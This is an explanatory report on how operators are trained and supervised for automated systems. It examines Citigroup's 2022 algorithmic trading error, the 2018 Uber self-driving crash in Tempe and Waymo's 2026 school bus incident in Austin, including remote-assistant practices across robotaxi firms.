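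CitiSmart sent 284 alerts in six seconds, one for each order it was passing to the algorithm, because each order was worth more than $25 million. The monitoring screen showed that the alerts came from a single desk and trader. The covering desk did not pass the alerts on. As prices fell, its staff answered questions from clients, called other trading desks and searched the news for an explanation. They did not at first connect the fall with an order from their own firm.

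A separate risk team watched for signs of a disorderly market, but its system filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts the order produced. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the order ended. It received no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake at 9:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. Citigroup's position was $800 million short and growing, when it should have been more than $1 billion long. The trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30 after several attempts, and neither regulator explains why it took more than one.

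The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30 per cent discount for settling. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, noted that this was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

### Training or interface design?

The two regulators fined Citigroup for missing and badly set limits, a poorly designed pop-up window and ineffective monitoring. Neither listed poor training among the firm's failings. The FCA found that the firm had too few people with the skills and experience to monitor its own desks' orders, but treated this as a staffing problem. It did not charge Citigroup with breaking the training duties in RTS 6, so the case does not establish whether the firm had met them.

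The most important missing limit was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the London desk had none. Such a block would have cancelled the whole basket before any of it reached the market. London did have a hard block on each order within a basket, but at $2 billion it was far too high, and Citigroup cut it to $250 million three days after the error.

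Citigroup had also loosened a control that suspended trading in a share when its price moved too far. It raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic was unsettling markets, and did not review it before the error. At 5 per cent, the control would have suspended more orders.

Up to this point, the main problem was the design of the system, and another competent, recently trained trader could have made the same mistake. Typing a number in the wrong field is an ordinary slip that more training would not reliably prevent. The check failed because PTE used a false price, and the display made the result look correct. Almost anyone could have missed the one useful warning at the bottom of the list.

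The final window did show $196 billion, so missing the error there is harder to excuse. A trader trained to say aloud or write down the intended value and compare it with the last screen before clicking would have had a good chance of catching the error. A subtler clue was that the screen displayed 58 million both as the number of units and, with a minus sign, as their value, which could only be right if one unit cost a dollar. An instructor could show trainees screens like this one, with a price feed missing, and ask which numbers they still trust. The trader accepted one field while others contradicted it, which fits the definition of automation bias, although we do not know whether the trader saw the other fields.

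Habit may explain the click better than ignorance does. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a PTE pop-up that was warning of a real problem, and explained that the desk often received the warning because of faults in market data and price limits. The PRA also reported an August 2020 finding by Citigroup's internal auditors that managers in the region did not monitor whether traders' overrides of soft blocks in PTE were appropriate. When most warnings are false and nobody reviews the overrides, traders learn to click through the warnings, and a yearly course is unlikely to undo that habit.

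Better windows would have made training more useful. PTE could have put the basket's total value first, shown hard and soft blocks separately and made the trader retype the amount before overriding. If it could not calculate the value, it could have stopped the trader from continuing. Citigroup's main fix was to add a hard block at $4 billion to the London system within two weeks. That would stop another $444 billion basket, but the limit is nearly 70 times the size of the basket the trader intended. A mistaken $2 billion order could still get through, so traders still need to read warnings and confirmation screens properly.

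Training might have achieved more for the covering desk. Its staff had the alerts on their screen within seconds and knew something was wrong in the market. They needed to recognise a burst of large orders from one internal trader and phone that trader. If they had done so within two minutes, and the trader had then taken three and a half minutes to find and cancel the order, as happened after 9:07, the algorithm would have run for under six minutes instead of nearly fourteen. A short exercise before each period of cover, using a recorded burst of alerts and a real phone call, could teach this. The desk would still have had to do two jobs at once while clients were asking about falling prices.

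The same desk was involved in an earlier incident in May 2018, when it split a rejected purchase order and sent part of it back to an exchange without knowing that there was a matching sale. The trader had not told the desk about the pair, and the monitoring system did not link the two orders. Citigroup lost $2.7 million and promised to educate its staff about communicating over large orders. The PRA did not report what that education covered, so we cannot tell from the repeated difficulty in 2022 whether the education was poor or concerned a different situation.

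Two other PRA findings are closer to gaps in knowledge. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in another part of the business changed limits in a pricing system about 985 times without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. The problem behind the November 2020 warning came from a software change that nobody had explained to the trading desk. RTS 6 requires firms to have procedures for telling the traders in charge of an algorithm about changes to how their systems work. A briefing could have corrected both gaps, though neither caused the May 2022 error.

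Training would not have helped in a third case. In May 2021 Citigroup's order router began sending about 600 orders a second in a single share. A software bug had switched off the control against duplicate orders four months earlier, so the staff who monitored the algorithm received no alert to act on. The exchange noticed first, at 14:27, and Citigroup's support team stopped the orders by 14:45, after the router had generated over a million.

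### AI models and the duty of AI literacy

RTS 6 applies to trading algorithms whether a programmer wrote their rules or a machine-learning model derived them from data. A "general understanding" is harder to define for a machine-learning model, since even its developers may be unable to explain why it placed a particular order. Compliance staff could still learn what data the developers used, which market conditions they tested and how to stop the model. Asking staff to predict the model's behaviour, as suggested earlier, would also show how well they understand it.

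In 2018 the FCA wrote that a consistent process for development and testing was particularly important where firms used machine learning, and that everyone involved had to understand the whole process as well as their own part in it. Its 2025 review has no separate findings on AI models, though the FCA told firms to make sure their testing kept pace with technology. The closest finding is about algorithms from outside suppliers. Some firms did not have a good technical understanding of how the supplier had developed them, and firms relied on the supplier's simulation tests. A firm that buys an AI model could easily have the same problem, with nobody on its own staff able to question the supplier's tests.

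The FCA's *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (March 2026) made the "safe and responsible adoption of new technology" a priority for trading firms and banks. This priority is too broad to establish how well a firm's traders or compliance staff must understand a model. *FCA outlines Regulatory Priorities for Wholesale Markets, and announces new initiatives*, by the law firm CMS, reported that the FCA also expected firms to have robust trading controls. Firms had reported 170 operational incidents in 2025, about a quarter of which began with an outside supplier.

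From 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act required organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that the staff who operate them had sufficient "AI literacy". The measures had to take account of people's knowledge and experience and of how the organisation used the system. Article 4 covered any trading model that met the Act's definition of an AI system, even if it was not in the Act's high-risk category. That definition excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a simple program that divides an order according to past trading volumes would probably fall outside it.

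In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the duty on organisations in Article 4 of the AI Act with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy. What a trading firm must do now under Article 4 depends on how lawmakers dealt with that proposal. The Act does not apply to a UK firm that has no connection with the EU. The training duties in RTS 6 do not depend on the AI Act, so a firm that trades with an AI model still has to specify the skills its staff need, train them and evaluate them regularly.

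## Why a trained operator missed the pedestrian in the 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the automated system and intervene when it erred. Uber had trained the operator for at least three weeks, including practice with pedestrians who step into the road away from a crossing. For five of the six seconds before the impact, she was looking down towards where she had put her phone.

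The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the most detailed account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own sensors and software. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route and travelling at 45 miles an hour, the speed limit. It was dark, but street lights lit the road. Herzberg was walking across about 380 feet from the nearest marked crossing. Her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, which may have affected her judgement.

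The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing the road away from a crossing. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

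The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before any hard braking, so that the car would not brake sharply for false alarms and the operator had a chance to take over. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. It could not, so with 0.2 seconds left the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator began to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour, and braked only after the impact. The alert came too late to help, so the operator would have had to notice the danger herself.

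The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two sets of radar might interfere and the brakes were not designed to prioritize between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the factory system on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the results suggest that Uber had disabled a useful safeguard.

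A camera facing the driver's seat showed that the operator spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes before the crash. Records from streaming companies show that her account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59, and the crash happened at 9:58. She told investigators that her own phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data show that she had not touched it for about 19 minutes.

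The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, as Herzberg was entering the lane next to it. If the operator had braked as hard as possible within the next 1.9 seconds, the car would have stopped short of her. That left little time to notice a person in dark clothes, judge where she was going and brake, but Uber told its operators to keep a foot hovering above the brake so that they could react quickly. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car at 5 miles an hour could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. The test shows that the road was visible enough, but the officer was looking for a pedestrian, so it doesn't show how soon an ordinary driver would have reacted.

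### What Uber had taught the operator

Uber required applicants for the job to be at least 21 and have one to three years of driving experience, depending on age. It accepted up to three minor violations, such as speeding, in the previous three years. It rejected anyone with a major violation in that period, such as driving without insurance, or a serious one in the previous seven years, such as drink-driving. The operator joined in June 2017 with two speeding violations from the previous two years and two violations from 2008, so her record met the standard.

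The operator spent her first week of training in Tempe, though most trainees spent theirs in Pittsburgh. Trainees spent three days in a classroom learning Uber's policies, procedures and values, then two days getting used to the car and driving it manually. Uber covered its ban on phone use that week and included it in a policy booklet, but operators did not sign a separate copy of the ban.

Trainees spent most of the second week on a closed course and on the road. They practised handling the car and making decisions in critical situations, such as meeting an aggressive driver. On the closed course, they used motorised dummies to practise scanning for pedestrians on and away from crossings. They also learned how to operate the automated system, what its limits were and how to hold their hands just off the wheel. They had to pass a written test and a driving test to continue.

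In the third week, trainees returned to their home base and learned the routes they would supervise. A mentor coached them and rode with them on public roads while the car drove itself. At the end, the mentor either approved them or decided they needed more training.

This course covered the hazard in the crash unusually well. The operator and her colleagues told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks while the cars drove themselves. After qualifying, she attended recurrent training and completed the Tempe route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had never disciplined her, and it rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative, and an operator could meet all three while often looking away from the road.

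The training was weaker on sustained monitoring. The written and driving tests were unlikely to show whether trainees would keep watching through an uneventful hour. On a closed course with dummies, trainees would expect something to step out in front of them. Uber's rule about hovering hands and feet was meant to keep operators vigilant, but it only works if they follow it when nobody is checking.

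### Why the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge

The NTSB found that the operator's licence, driving experience and knowledge of the automated system were not factors in the crash. It also found no evidence of fatigue or impairment, although nobody tested her for drugs or alcohol. It concluded that the probable cause was that she failed to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Uber contributed by assessing safety risks poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing also contributed.

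This finding means that the operator knew how the car worked and what her job was, not that her training was good enough. More lessons on the phone ban or on pedestrians would have repeated what she already knew. Training in how to stay attentive might have helped, and the lack of measures against complacency could include a lack of such training. Most research on how well that kind of training works comes from laboratory experiments.

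Complacency is also an uncertain explanation, because the operator's attention does not seem to have worn out gradually during the drive. The show was already playing about three minutes before the car reached a public road. Her longest look down, 26.5 seconds, came about a quarter of an hour into the drive, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. Bainbridge thought people could monitor a quiet display for half an hour, well beyond that point.

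A habit built up over months fits the evidence better. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, argued this in a statement attached to the report, pointing out that the operator had already completed the route 73 times. Nobody can confirm that she had such a habit, or say when it began, because investigators found no sign that Uber had watched any of her earlier recordings.

### What had changed around her

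When the operator began her training, Uber put two people in every test car. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The other sat beside them with a laptop and recorded anything unusual that the car or other road users did, which Uber called tagging. In September and October 2017, Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars. The operator had started training as a tagger and moved to the single-operator role on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

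The NTSB accepted that the tablet made tagging easier, but a lone operator still had more to do than the person in the driver's seat had before, and now had to look away from the road occasionally to use it. Uber had also removed the colleague who helped watch the road and whose presence reminded the operator to watch it. The operator in the crash probably would not have streamed a television show for 40 minutes with a colleague in the next seat, unless the colleague had also stopped caring about the rule.

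The change also weakened supervision. Uber encouraged operators to report their own violations and those of their peers, but a lone operator had no peer in the car to notice phone use. The remaining check was the camera facing the driver's seat. Uber said managers reviewed recordings at random, but it could not document how often. It told investigators that these checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of a possible violation. The Tempe centre had 16 supervisors for 254 operators.

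Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used the recordings to identify 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine, even though its disciplinary policy called for dismissal for using a phone while operating a vehicle. The number of violators was probably higher, since Uber seldom checked the recordings without a prior report. If the operator in Tempe had behaved on earlier shifts as she did on the night of the crash, a few minutes of video from any of those shifts would probably have shown it.

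Those 18 cases were a warning to Uber that phone use in moving test cars was not limited to one trained operator. Retraining half of the operators involved may have worked as a reprimand, but it probably taught them nothing about the rule. At the time, Uber had no safety division or full-time safety manager. Its head of operations also managed safety, but had no experience doing so.

### Which of Uber's remedies were training

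Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, it had changed much more than the test route.

| | Before the crash | After testing resumed | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial course | At least three weeks | At least three weeks, with 30 hours of instruction and evaluation before operating a test car | Training |
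| Later training | Recurrent classes | Annual recertification, plus remedial training | Training |
| People in the car | One | Two | Staffing |
| Check on attention | Recorded video, rarely reviewed | Camera that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor | Supervision |
| Time in the driver's seat | Up to 10 hours, with a break after 4.5 | Up to 4 hours a shift, with a break after 2 | Scheduling |
| Phone rule | Part of a booklet | Separate document that each operator signs | Supervision |
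| Volvo's automatic braking | Off when Uber's software drove | On | Design |
| Maximum test speed | 45 miles an hour | 25 miles an hour | Test conditions |

The minimum length of the course stayed the same, but its content changed to cover distraction, fatigue, emergency manoeuvres, the limits of both Uber's and Volvo's systems, and communication between the two people in the car. Trainees still had to pass a written test and a driving test. Existing operators needed at least 30 more hours of training, mainly in driving skills and communication. The communication lessons were necessary because the staffing change put two people in each car, who could each assume that the other was watching.

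The attention monitor is also partly a training tool. When an operator looks away for several seconds, the supervisor receives a report, watches the video and decides what to do. Uber said it used these reports for coaching, which gives operators feedback during ordinary work on the skill that the original tests had missed. On the night of the crash, such a monitor would probably have chimed many times before the operator's final glance away from the road. A chime during that glance alone might have come too late.

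The NTSB wrote that the second operator and the monitoring began to address the failures of oversight, but it reported no measurement of how well operators watched the road after the changes. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time to avoid her. Unlike the earlier software, this version allowed for people crossing away from a crossing and took their earlier positions into account. Better software might therefore have prevented the death without any action by the operator.

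### The argument over blame

In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, who writes on human factors, agreed with the NTSB's description of how repeated routine trips reduce a driver's vigilance. Because he considered that loss inevitable, he found it inexplicable that the agency named the operator as the probable cause and Uber only as a contributor. He also argued that "automation complacency" is a folk-psychology term that places the fault inside a person's head.

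The NTSB's statement that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, especially when failures are rare, supports part of this objection. If that is so, a company that relies on one person to watch a car for hours should expect lapses. Landsberg used the word "complacency" to describe Uber, which he believed had removed the second operator because everything was going so well.

The agency calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding, so the pedestrian would probably have survived if the operator had not been distracted. It also described her 26.5-second look down as deliberate, and Landsberg stressed that the operator knew about the phone ban. Green's point about vigilance explains why someone's eyes might wander from a dull road. It explains less convincingly why she started a television show before the drive, though the dullness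 of the job may have made the show more tempting.

"Probable cause" is also not a finding of guilt, because under federal rules NTSB investigations do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities, and the law bars the agency's reports from civil claims for damages. The NTSB addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle officials and one to Uber, which it told to finish building a safety management system. The recommendations present the crash as a failure of organisations more clearly than the statement of probable cause does. Green still has a point about the statement's effect, because it is the sentence most people will read.

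Smart Cities Dive reported in 2019 that Arizona prosecutors had decided Uber was not criminally liable. In 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because of the plea, no jury weighed her conduct against Uber's decisions about staffing and oversight.

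### What test-driver standards ask for now

SAE International, an engineering standards body, published the first version of J3018, its guidance on training and overseeing safety operators, in 2015, three years before the crash, but companies did not have to follow it. The current version, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), covers the training of test drivers inside prototypes designed to do all of the driving, at least in some conditions. It does not cover people who drive or supervise vehicles remotely.

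SAE revised J3018 to include advice from an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), and raised it from an information report to a recommended practice, according to SAE International's *J3018 202012* (2020). That advice, *Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight Procedures* (AVSC, 2019), was published in the same month as the crash report. Its title lists oversight, the area where Uber had been weakest, alongside selection and training.

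According to Gardner Web's *SAE Updates Standards for AV Test Drivers*, which is undated and may describe an earlier revision of the advice, SAE recommended classroom lessons on defensive driving, situational awareness and the technology, and practice on simulators, closed tracks and public roads. It also recommended teaching emergency handling and evasive driving to drivers of early prototypes, who have to intervene more often. SAE advised having two people in each car to share the work and keep each other attentive. Uber's course already covered much of this training in 2018, so adding the second person would have been the bigger change.

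The UK equivalent is PAS 1884, *Safety Operators in Automated Vehicle Testing and Trialling* (2021), a guide for organisations that run trials, published by BSI, the national standards body. It applies to operators who sit in the vehicle or stand outside it with the vehicle always in sight. It covers how to select operators, whether they are fit to drive and what experience they need. Training starts with the skills to drive the ordinary version of the vehicle, then covers the particular trial. CiTTi Magazine's *UK public positive about self-driving vehicles, BSI finds* lists hazards, safety protocols and the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive itself among the training topics.

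PAS 1884 also covers skills tests and refresher training, and it makes the organisation responsible for maintaining its operators' skills. This is sensible because an operator cannot arrange her own refresher course or decide how often someone reviews her recordings.

US states have set their own conditions for testing automated cars. Pennsylvania published guidance in July 2018, and state officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced it. It called for companies testing above 25 miles an hour to have either a second person in the front of the car or enhanced training for a single operator. The Tempe crash gives little reason to think these are equivalent. Extra driving skill would not have helped an operator who was looking at her phone, but a colleague could have told her to put it away.

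California has required permits for testing self-driving cars since 2014. Its rules before 2026 required the manufacturer to certify that each test driver met the state's requirements, according to Justia's *California Code of Regulations*. The NTSB listed specialised training among the permit conditions, and operators had to be driving or actively monitoring the car. Companies also had to report each year how often an operator or the system had switched off the automation. Critics argued that this encouraged companies to keep the automation running in riskier situations to improve their figures. The same incentive could discourage an operator from taking over early.

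California approved a comprehensive update to its autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must still test first with a driver in the vehicle and then without one before they can apply to run a commercial service. Each phase of testing must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to Truck News' *California sets rules for testing, deployment of autonomous trucks*. Companies must now also report safety data such as system failures and hard braking. The Teamsters union has sued over the part of the rules that allows driverless heavy trucks, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*.

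A minimum test distance ensures that a company has some experience before it removes the driver, but not that anyone watched the road or learned from what the car did. Uber's fleet had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If each trip was a full lap, that is roughly 560,000 miles, more than ten times California's minimum for a light vehicle. Uber's operators routinely encountered people crossing the road away from crosswalks, but its software still did not allow for them.

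## How robotaxi remote assistants are trained, and the school bus error in Austin

A robotaxi in commercial service has nobody in the driver's seat, unlike Uber's test car. When its software has low confidence in its reading of the road, it sends a question to a remote assistant, who may be in an office in another state or country. On 12 January 2026, a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent an assistant in Michigan a question about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", although the signals were on, and the car drove past the bus while pupils were boarding.

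### Advice and driving

Remote assistants need different training from remote drivers, who control a vehicle by hand over a delayed connection. Assistants only advise a vehicle that drives itself, so they mostly have to interpret camera images correctly and answer the software's queries.

Waymo's remote assistants answer a car's request, usually within seconds, then go back into a pool to wait for a request from another car. Because they don't watch any particular car, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a common comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish. Some requests are as simple as checking whether a passenger has left the car or whether the seats are clean. In others, the assistant suggests a path around an obstacle.

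Some remote staff can do more than advise the car. Tesla lets its staff drive a robotaxi as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour, for instance to move a car that has stopped in a bad place. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained assistants prompt a car stuck beside the shoulder of a fast road to creep forward at 2 miles an hour. By February 2026 nobody had used it outside training, so assistants can only keep up the skill through recurrent training.

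### What happened in Austin

The fullest official account of the error is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It is preliminary, gives no probable cause and does not mention the assistant's training.

At about 7:55 a.m., the school bus was stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing, and both stop arms, the folding stop signs on the driver's side, were extended. The weather was clear. The empty Waymo was travelling in the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

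Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its question, "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car went by on the Waymo's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo and the car behind it drove on while the stop arms were still out. In all, six vehicles passed the bus. There was no crash, but Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus showing these signals.

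The trouble with school buses began before this answer. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had folded back, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo changed its software that November and announced a recall of about 3,000 cars in December. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the Austin school district had documented 23 illegal passes by late January, some of them after the recall.

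The NTSB has since added an incident from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). On 9 November NHTSA began examining whether the software fix had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

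The NTSB links an assistant's answer to only one of these incidents. The recall treats the behaviour of September 2025 as a software defect, so better-trained assistants could have prevented at most some of the illegal passes. The final report may take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, or 12 to 24, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

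### Why an assistant might answer "No"

It isn't publicly known what the assistant saw or thought, or how long the answer took. Several explanations fit the facts, and they call for different remedies.

The remote assistant may have had a poor view of the bus. A passing car could have hidden the lights for a moment, and a flashing lamp is dark in some frames of a video. Training can teach assistants to watch for several flashes and to look for the stop arms, which stay out the whole time, but it can't improve the camera's position or the image quality.

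*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report on remote assistance across the industry by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, raises the possibility that a slow connection had given the assistant an outdated picture. Waymo puts the median delay from its US offices at about 150 milliseconds. An ordinary delay is unlikely to explain the answer, because the signals had already been on long enough for the Waymo to stop and four other cars to pass. The median does not rule out an unusually bad connection, which might explain it.

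The prompt's wording is a more likely explanation. It combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could answer either, and someone in a hurry could take "signals" to mean turn signals. A course can teach what each prompt means, but splitting the question in two would work for everybody, including an assistant who is tired at the end of a shift. An "unsure" button would also help, if assistants don't already have one.

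Ignorance of Texas law is a less likely cause, because the assistant only had to say what was visible, not whether the car had to wait. Local knowledge could still have mattered indirectly. An assistant who knows that oncoming traffic must also stop on an undivided road understands what a wrong "No" would lead to, and may look again before answering.

Four other drivers gave a misleading cue by passing the bus as though its signals were off. An assistant who saw them may have assumed they were right. An instructor could show trainees recordings in which every other driver is breaking the law.

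Time pressure may also have contributed to the error. Waymo told Markey in its letter that it measures assistants by the accuracy and speed of their answers. There is no evidence that the assistant was rushing that morning, but people tend to answer quickly when they know a manager is timing them. Training assistants to take care will have little effect if their managers reward speed.

Assistants who aren't hurried could make the same error out of habit. Waymo says its cars often request help even when they could confidently proceed, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant has answered. Assistants may learn from this that their answers seldom matter. If the buses they are asked about also usually have their signals off, they will come to expect the answer "No". Ordinary work won't correct this, because active signals would be rare. Practice sessions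 can include active signals much more often than they occur on the road, and managers can mix recorded cases with known answers into a normal shift.

The earlier test for training gaps was whether another competent, recently trained person would have failed in the same position. Investigators could approximate it here by showing the same images and prompt to other certified assistants and counting how many answer "No". If most do, Waymo should change the prompt or the view before it changes the training course. If hardly any do, the original assistant's training record and recent workload become more relevant.

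Waymo could also rely less on any one assistant's answer. If an assistant wrongly says that the signals are on, an empty car waits for a minute, but a wrong "No" could send a car towards a child crossing the road. Because the second error is more dangerous, the software could keep the car stopped until the stop arms fold back, or require two assistants to agree before the car passes a school bus.

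### Why the car followed the advice

All seven companies that answered Markey assured him that their vehicles would not act on unsafe advice. Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The assurance is more convincing when the car's own sensors can check the advice independently of the assistant. In an example from Waymo's letter, an assistant suggests a route, but the car detects a cyclist about to enter it and waits.

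On East Oltorf Street, the car's query was about the same fact its software needed to determine, so the software may have had no better evidence for overruling the reply. The path past the bus was also physically clear, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. Assistants who are taught that the vehicle rejects bad advice also need to know when it cannot, or the assistant and the car may each rely on the other.

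### How seven companies hire and train

On 3 February 2026, Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent seven companies 14 questions about their remote staff. He published their replies with his report on 31 March. The first reply in the file, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), is from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. The table draws on the replies and, for most of the delays, on Markey's report. The delays are one-way, in milliseconds (ms).

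| Company | Licence | Training described | Test before live work | Delay | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US, with five years' driving history | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice | Skill assessments | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | US | Multi-day "bootcamp", simulations, supervised work with live vehicles | Scored test of knowledge and simulator performance | 100–140 ms, worst case 500 ms | No |
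| Motional | US, with a few exceptions for disability | About 60 days of classroom, closed-course and supervised work | Not described | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | US, with a clean record | Almost no detail | "Qualification programs" | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | US, held for three years | Classroom and behind the wheel | Simulated cases, scored by a team lead | Not given | Up to 10 mph |
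| Waymo | US or Philippine, with five years' clean record | Lectures, shadowing, simulations, supervised live work | Certification for each type of request | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | No, apart from the 2 mph prompts |
| Zoox | US | Little detail; extra training for new tools and areas | Regular tests, no detail | Worst case 333 ms | No |

Only Motional says how long its training takes, which is 60 days. That is far longer than Uber's three-week course, but the length doesn't show how many school buses, police officers or flooded roads a trainee practises with. None of the letters includes a syllabus or a pass rate. May Mobility describes its sequence most clearly. Trainees must pass the scored test before they work with a live vehicle, first away from public roads and then on them, closely supervised at both stages.

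Waymo's letter gives the most detail on practice material. Trainees work through simulations that replay real recorded events, and the software sends a request only to an assistant who holds the certificate for it. All assistants retrain and recertify every six months. This comes fairly close to a real test of competence. The assistant in Novi presumably held the certificate for the school bus prompt, since the software is designed to require it, but still gave the wrong answer. One wrong answer is weak evidence against the test, because even a very accurate assistant will sometimes be wrong. The error rate on that prompt would be much better evidence, but Waymo has not published it.

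Companies recruit different kinds of people as remote assistants. May Mobility requires experience of remote operations and prefers a degree in a relevant field. Tesla looks for people who have worked in ride-hailing and know the local driving laws. Aurora has retrained some of its former truck test drivers. Waymo tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, which is sensible because assistants may have to spot a red light on a small image, and training cannot correct colour blindness.

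The argument over licences is about Waymo, which was the only company with staff overseas. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines. They must hold a Philippine driving licence, speak English at an upper-intermediate level and learn local US road rules. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for a US driving exam. The objection has some force, because a licence, unlike a company's own course, is independent evidence that someone once knew the rules. But a licence from one US state doesn't show that the holder knows another state's road signs and driving habits, and an assistant in Michigan gave a car in Austin the wrong answer. A short test on the rules of each city where the cars operate would suit the job better than either licence.

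Delay matters most for remote driving. Markey's report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and says nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies that allows remote driving, gave no figure for its delay. It said that it limits speed and acceleration, checks the connection first and starts remote driving only from a standstill. At 10 miles an hour, a car travels about four and a half feet in 300 milliseconds. Remote drivers have to brake early enough to allow for that, and they can learn to do so only by practicing with a realistic delay.

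### Mistakes, emergencies and long shifts

A company's response to an error affects what its staff learn. Waymo withdraws an assistant's certification at once and requires remedial training before the assistant returns to live work. Tesla also takes people off duty for coaching when an audit finds a gap in their knowledge. May Mobility counsels the assistant one to one and turns the event into a simulation that others can learn from.

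Aurora says it investigates how the error happened and may change its tools or procedures as a result. This is a better first step than retraining the assistant, which assumes that the training was at fault. Decertifying an assistant immediately may be prudent when passengers are in the cars, but it could also discourage assistants from reporting doubts about their own answers.

Waymo reserves emergencies for its Event Response Team, senior US staff who also deal with police and arrange towing. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run across the street near a school, leaving her with minor injuries. According to the NTSB, an assistant in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Staff in this role need practice in talking to a frightened passenger or a police officer, which they don't get from answering yes-or-no prompts.

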